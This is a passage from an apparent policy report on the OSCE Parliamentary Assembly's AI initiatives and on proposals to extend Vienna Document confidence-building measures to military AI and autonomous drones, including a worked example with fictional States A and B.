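| Strengthen collaboration between national institutions and technology companies (The Hague, 2026) | Any meeting or partnership would do | No |
| Remain responsive to rapid technological developments (The Hague, 2026) | Nothing in particular | No |

Having a law satisfies only the first stage. An ombudsman may have the power to demand documents but no engineer who can understand them, so how often the institution has used that power also matters.

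Many requests fall between the two groups, and legislators can make them checkable by adding detail. A request for "transparency" in workplace decisions becomes checkable if employers must tell workers when software has ranked them for dismissal and give reasons on request. Requests about military AI are harder to make checkable because, although a defence ministry can publish its policy on legal review, outsiders will rarely see a review of an actual weapon.

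### The Special Representative and the decentralised use of AI

The Assembly created the post of Special Representative on AI in the summer after Lisbon. Its president, Pia Kauma, appointed the Slovenian legislator Tine Novak in August 2024, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*. Novak's tasks included studying whether a dedicated AI committee was feasible and how AI could make the Assembly more efficient.

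Federica Onori, an Italian member, has been the Assembly's Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence since September 2025. According to *Report of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence* (Onori, 2026), the mandate is to examine what AI means for security, human rights and governance, promote debate among parliaments, liaise with AI policymakers, monitor the effects on democratic institutions, and advise the Assembly's president. The list no longer includes the committee. The mandate gives Onori no power to demand answers from a government.

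Onori spent her first months mostly in meetings. In January 2026 she spent two days in Vienna mapping the AI activities of OSCE bodies, the OSCE PA reported. She also worked with other parliamentary assemblies and issued a statement on AI-enabled abuse, which harms women and children most. In Rome in February she argued for combining regulation with growth and competitiveness (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence highlights the need to protect*, 2026). That month she contributed to all three general committees, and she told colleagues that she had chosen to do so because AI affects all of their subjects (Onori, *Intervention of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

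The main finding of the February report is that OSCE bodies already use AI in their programmes and operations, "albeit in a decentralised manner". Onori lists uses in anti-corruption work, support for counter-terrorism and police, early warning of conflicts, media freedom, and the analysis of energy and climate data. The officials she met stressed that a human should stay involved and the tools must respect human rights.

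This finding deserves more attention because an early-warning tool that misreads local news could mislead diplomats about where violence is likely, and a tool for police work can harm individuals. The report does not name any system, supplier or error rate, or describe a common OSCE rule for choosing or testing such tools. Decentralised use may be sensible, since climate analysts and police trainers need different software. But legislators who ask governments for transparency about public-sector AI could reasonably ask the OSCE to publish a list of the AI tools it uses. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Reports* page includes a further report by Onori from July 2026, which readers can check for any progress.

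### The proposed committee and the response of governments

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's plan for an AI committee has become more tentative. In Porto, the Assembly proposed "the establishment" of an ad hoc committee to compare countries' AI rules and exchange good practice. In The Hague, it proposed only "considering the creation" of one. Money may be a reason, since the Porto session also passed a resolution on stabilising the Assembly's finances.

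The Standing Committee, which brings together the heads of the national delegations, would probably decide whether to create an AI committee. It unanimously agreed to set up the Assembly's counter-terrorism committee in 2017, according to BelTA's *OSCE PA to set up new ad hoc committee on anti-terrorism* (2017). No announcement of an AI committee had been found by early December 2026. Legislators debated human rights and AI at their autumn meeting in Andorra that October, but the account by PABSEC, the parliamentary assembly of the Black Sea countries, does not mention a new committee.

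There is little sign so far that governments have acted on any of these texts. The Assembly makes each declaration available to parliaments and governments. The Dutch Senate's website has a copy of the Vancouver text, but this shows only that the Senate received it. Onori's February report contains no example of a law or policy that a State adopted in response. New labelling laws in EU countries would be poor evidence of the Assembly's influence, because the EU's AI Act has its own labelling rules.

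Follow-up is weak partly because members did not ask for much. In 2024 they told their counter-terrorism committee to support the resolution on AI and terrorism, and the committee's vice-chair, Emanuele Loperfido, joined a three-day course for legislators on that subject, the OSCE PA reported. The course took place in the Philippines, which is not an OSCE participating State. The 2026 resolution on AI governance does not assign anyone to report on what States do. Another resolution in the same volume, on governments that misuse financial rules and Interpol against critics abroad, requires a special representative to report every year on its implementation, including how States have responded.

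## Reducing the risk of military misunderstanding over AI

Parliamentarians meeting in The Hague asked for confidence-building measures for AI. These would have to come from the Forum for Security Co-operation, which already oversees the Vienna Document. But that document's measures rely mostly on counting soldiers and heavy weapons, and new software can let a drone choose its own targets without changing the count.

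### How military AI could cause a crisis nobody intended

One government may misread what another is building. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, compared French, Russian and British statements. All three supported human control over weapons but set different thresholds for autonomy. France ruled out only "fully" autonomous weapons, while Britain kept the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, a much stricter definition than most governments use. A State could therefore field an air defence system it considers ordinary and alarm a neighbour that considers it an autonomous weapon. If the neighbour then automates its own forces to keep up, both become less secure.

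AI may also speed up a crisis. In *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty*, a paper for the Forum, Vestner (2021) asked whether leaders would still have time to consider alternatives or ways to de-escalate. If two armies let software choose a response within seconds, they could exchange fire before either defence minister heard of the first shot.

Systems can also fail. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose navigation software breaks down, sending it into a rival's airspace in what looks like an attack. Models can misidentify targets when conditions differ from their training data or when an enemy has tampered with that data, and operators may trust the result anyway.

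Armed forces already have dangerous encounters without AI. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction, but *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) notes that intercepted communications suggest the pilot fired deliberately after an ambiguous command from the ground. If software had made the decision, there might have been no conversation to intercept, and the best evidence would be in the logs of the country that fired.

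### The Vienna Document's tools, and who still uses them

During the Cold War, governments feared that the other alliance would use a huge exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The Helsinki Final Act therefore required early notice of exercises with 25,000 or more troops, according to an OSCE history of the measures. States adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and have since lowered the threshold. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the current figures:

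| Forces in the exercise | State must notify the others | State must invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |

Reaching any one of these figures is enough. For amphibious landings, helicopter landings and parachute assaults, a State must invite observers when 3,500 or more troops take part. The rules otherwise largely exclude air and naval forces.

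States also exchange data every year on their force structure, manpower and major weapons. A separate exchange on defence planning covers policy, doctrine, budgets and major purchases. Inspectors from other States can observe military activities, but a host need not accept more than three inspections a year. Evaluation visits, which check the data a State has sent, have their own quota.

A State worried about another's unusual and significant military activity can ask for an explanation, and no numerical threshold applies. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can request a meeting, and either State can ask for a joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum. Several States tried this procedure in 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine.

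States can easily stay under the thresholds because, as Graef explains, the rules assume a single exercise under one command in one country. A large multinational manoeuvre can therefore fall below them in each country it passes through. On 26 January 2022, about a month before it invaded Ukraine, Russia told the Forum that its exercise with Belarus did not reach the thresholds (UK Government, *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*).

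Russia still attends the Forum but has stopped taking part in much of the Vienna Document. It suspended inspections in January 2022, citing COVID-19, and both Russia and Ukraine later left the annual data exchange, according to Graef. In May 2025 Estonia, then chairing the Forum, asked why Russia had sent no defence-planning data for 2024, according to a Russian statement to the Forum. Russia cited reciprocity in reply and complained that Czechia and Ukraine had not sent it their calendars of military activities. NATO and EU members no longer carry out inspections in Russia or Belarus. As of March 2025, no state had used the procedure for unusual military activity since March 2022.

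### A worked example: the drone company

State A and State B are fictional neighbours with poor relations. State A forms a company of 150 soldiers with 400 small drones, which they launch from trucks. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software finds and attacks military vehicles inside it. In spring the company moves close to State B's border for a two-week exercise. Both States comply fully with the Vienna Document.

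| Tool | Would it reveal the company? |
|---|---|
| Annual data exchange | Probably not: the soldiers disappear into a larger unit's total, and small drones are not among the heavy weapons listed |
| Defence-planning exchange | Perhaps, if State A mentions the drones in its doctrine or lists them as a major purchase |
| Notice and observation of exercises | No: 150 soldiers are far below 9,000 |
| Inspection | Only if inspectors happen to visit, and they would see the drones but not the software |
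| Consultation on unusual activity | Only after State B has noticed the company by other means |

State A could exercise with 59 such companies, which have 23,600 drones between them, and still have only 8,850 troops in the field. Lowering the troop threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to cover one company would also cover nearly every routine exercise in Europe. Counting drones would make more sense, but it would not distinguish a drone that a soldier steers from an identical one that picks its own targets.

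For State B, consultation is the most useful of these tools because it can be used to ask about purpose, which matters more here than numbers. But State B can only ask if it knows about the company. A country with good satellites and spies probably would, but a small country without them might not find out until there was a crash.

### Miotto's proposal: explain the hardware, leave the software secret

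Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, starts from what States might realistically accept. No army will publish the weaknesses of its AI, and experts disagree about whether such systems can be tested reliably. But a neighbouring State often cares more about why a drone is at the border than about how well its software works. Miotto therefore recommends voluntary measures that cover the weapons and the plans for using them. These measures are based on parts of the Vienna Document that get little attention.

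In the example, State A would include the drones in its defence-planning data, along with the budget, the research spending and the doctrine for their use. State B could ask for clarification and raise the subject at the annual meeting where States review how they carry out the Vienna Document. State A would also invite foreign officers to a demonstration, as States already must for new types of major weapons. It would not have to hand over the code to show how the drones search an area.

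Suppose one of State A's drones loses its way and crashes inside State B. Under the Vienna Document's existing procedure for hazardous military incidents, State A should explain what happened through a designated contact point. Miotto proposes that States use this procedure for AI failures, then share the location, the type of system and the nature of the fault over the OSCE's Communications Network, which carries Vienna Document data. Over time, States would learn from these reports which failures are common, and a government that knows drones often stray is less likely to treat the next one as an attack.

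The incident procedure is the strongest part of the proposal because it needs no new definition of AI, and State A has its own reason to use it, since silence after a crash could bring retaliation. The demonstration is weaker because a small drone may not count as a "major" weapon, and a software update in October could change the system that foreign officers saw in March. States would therefore have to report significant changes in what a system may do on its own, as well as new hardware.

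The defence-planning exchange would be the main source of advance information about AI, but it is one of the exchanges for which Russia sent no data for 2024. Miotto also suggests discussing AI at the High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar, but States have held it only every five years since 2001. Graef points out that the Vienna Document sets no such limit, so they could agree to hold it more often.

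Favaro (2022), in *Strengthening the OSCE's role in strategic stability*, proposes that states voluntarily describe what an autonomous system targets, how it decides to engage, and whether a human can override it. This is closer to what State B most needs to know. State A could explain in a page that its drones attack only military vehicles, stay inside an area an officer has approved, and can be recalled with a button. State B could not verify this, but if a drone later attacked a building, State B would know that either the system had failed or State A had misled it.

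### Nadibaidze's proposal: a commitment to human control

Nadibaidze proposes going beyond an exchange of information to a political declaration in which OSCE States commit to keeping human control over the use of force. It could form part of the Vienna Document or come from a new working group. States discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have long argued over what counts as one. A commitment to human control would avoid that argument and would also apply to weapons already in use, such as partly automated air defences. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly had already gone further in its 2019 Luxembourg Declaration, urging States to support negotiations on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

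A general commitment would have the same weakness as the Hague Declaration's wording on command. State A could sign it and point to the operator who marks the area, even though nobody approves the individual attacks. Nadibaidze therefore wants the declaration to include a common definition, but States had already failed to agree on one, and she acknowledges that nobody can verify how much control a State really keeps.

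A narrower text might do more good. States could commit to limiting the duration and area of each mission, keeping the ability to recall the system, and naming the officer responsible. State A could comply without revealing any code, and State B would have specific questions to ask after an incident, though it would still have to take some of the answers on trust.

### What States have said in the Forum

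Armenia chaired the Forum's dialogue on "new generation warfare" on 12 May 2021, months after it and Azerbaijan both used drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh war. According to the OSCE (2021), Colonel Zhirayr Amirkhanyan of the Armenian defence ministry said arms control should manage the disruptive effects of new weapons. Sarah Grand-Clément of the UN's disarmament research institute said the pace and scale of technological change were new. Vestner argued that the OSCE had better tools for reducing uncertainty than other organisations.

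A month later, more than 250 people joined an online discussion, reported in the OSCE's *Dialogue and engagement needed for addressing security threats and new technologies* (2021). The physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed extending existing CSBMs to cyber forces, while allowing for their greater need for secrecy. Andrei Zagorski, a scholar at a Russian state research institute, said the return to mutual deterrence made arms control more important. The Russian government later took a much less supportive position.

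In January 2025 Spain, as the Forum's incoming chair, proposed a dialogue on the responsible military use of new technologies. Graef reports that Russia objected that the Forum was the wrong place and pointed to the UN weapons talks in Geneva. The dialogue went ahead on 26 February, with two security researchers and a Portuguese international lawyer as speakers. Relations were poor enough that the meeting's agenda, in the OSCE's *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*, lists the war in Ukraine twice, once under the Western name and once under the Russian one.

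At the meeting, the EU called for humans to make decisions on the use of force and remain accountable for them. Its *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) favours prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with international law and regulating other systems with autonomous features. It also links the subject to an existing OSCE commitment, the Code of Conduct on military matters, which requires States to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of force. Officials can therefore cite the Code without waiting for a new agreement on AI. But the EU did not propose any exchange of information, notification or other CSBM.

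Ukraine and ten other countries aligned themselves with the statement, bringing its support to 38 of the 57 participating States. The text also accuses Russia of using new technologies in its war. Ukraine's position is more complicated than its support for the statement suggests, because both armies rely heavily on drones with increasingly autonomous functions, and Ukraine could hardly accept limits that Russia did not. A search found no American statement from the meeting.

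In April 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) complained that the Structured Dialogue, an informal series of OSCE security talks, was taking up the modernisation of the Vienna Document, which it said belonged only to the Forum. Russia also wants new military technology discussed outside the Forum, so a proposal to add AI to the Vienna Document would face both objections.

### Three objections to AI measures

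Software is much harder to count than missiles or tanks, as Favaro notes. A State can copy a program onto a thousand drones overnight, and an inspector who sees the drones learns little about what they will do. Miotto addresses this by concentrating on hardware, plans and incidents. This works for confidence-building, but it would not support a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, because nobody could prove that a State had complied.

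A second objection is that governments do not know enough about AI's effects to design good measures. Vestner accepted in 2021 that this made CSBMs hard to create, but replied that States could already tell each other what tasks they use AI for, how it fits into their command structures, and how they keep humans in control. The uncertainty is itself a reason to exchange this information. The objection is also weaker now, because the war in Ukraine has given armies years of experience with drones. Armies know less about how two largely automated forces would behave in a crisis. Tabletop exercises, which Miotto lists among existing proposals, could help them learn about this without revealing real systems.

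The most serious obstacle is a lack of political will on both sides. Most NATO and EU members have declined to discuss confidence- and security-building measures with Russia while it fights in Ukraine, because they think this would treat its violations as normal. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). She also called talks with the West on conventional arms unfeasible until they address what Russia considers the root causes of the crisis, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026). The Russian state owns both outlets, so they are a reliable guide to its official line.

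Favaro replies that like-minded States could start among themselves. They could test a reporting form or an incident procedure, but countries such as France and Germany are not the most likely to mistake each other's drones for an attack. The OSCE's history provides a better reply. Talks in Madrid nearly collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, but neutral States drafted a compromise that combined military talks with human rights commitments. The conference that followed agreed on the forerunner of the Vienna Document in 1986. But Graef, who recounts this history, also stresses that the major powers had to be willing to engage, and so far neither Russia nor most Western governments have shown that willingness on military AI.

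### The Geneva conference and the cyber model

More than 200 people from 50 participating States attended Switzerland's conference on anticipating technologies in Geneva on 7 and 8 May 2026. The AI panel discussed early warning and conflict prevention. Participants saw Peace Navigator, an AI platform for planning and monitoring peace efforts, and experts said such tools must be transparent and respect human rights. Sarah Spencer warned in *UK statement to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference* that new technologies increase the risk of escalation. She saw the OSCE's role as encouraging dialogue and responsible use.

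*Anticipating Technologies* (2026), the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's summary, ends with ten recommendations, which carry only the chair's authority. It recommends that states build up their capacity for foresight and develop a coherent OSCE approach to new technologies, and that OSCE bodies use more scientific expertise and strengthen confidence-building. None of the ten includes a specific military measure, such as an AI entry in the data exchange or a procedure for drone incidents.

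The OSCE has a more practical precedent in cyber security. Between 2013 and 2016, States adopted 16 voluntary confidence-building measures, including exchanging information on cyber doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. Cyber weapons present much the same difficulty as AI because they are secret, made of code and impossible to count from outside. It is encouraging that States were still adding measures after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

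Miotto calls the cyber measures a success, but the evidence shows only that States adopted them, not that they prevented a crisis. The measures are voluntary, which helps explain why States could agree on them but also lets a government take part while revealing very little. An AI version could begin with a contact point for incidents involving autonomous systems and a short yearly statement of each State's policy on human control. Neither would require inspectors or access to code.

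No AI-specific CSBM had been found by early December 2026. Miotto wrote in 2025 that the Vienna Document did not cover military AI and was unlikely to do so soon. States had proposed more than 100 amendments to it since 2011, by Graef's count, and adopted four minor ones. Any new measure would probably be a Forum decision, with a code beginning "FSC.DEC". Less formal steps may appear in the records of the June 2026 security review, the September forum in Prague and the cyber working group's November briefing on AI.
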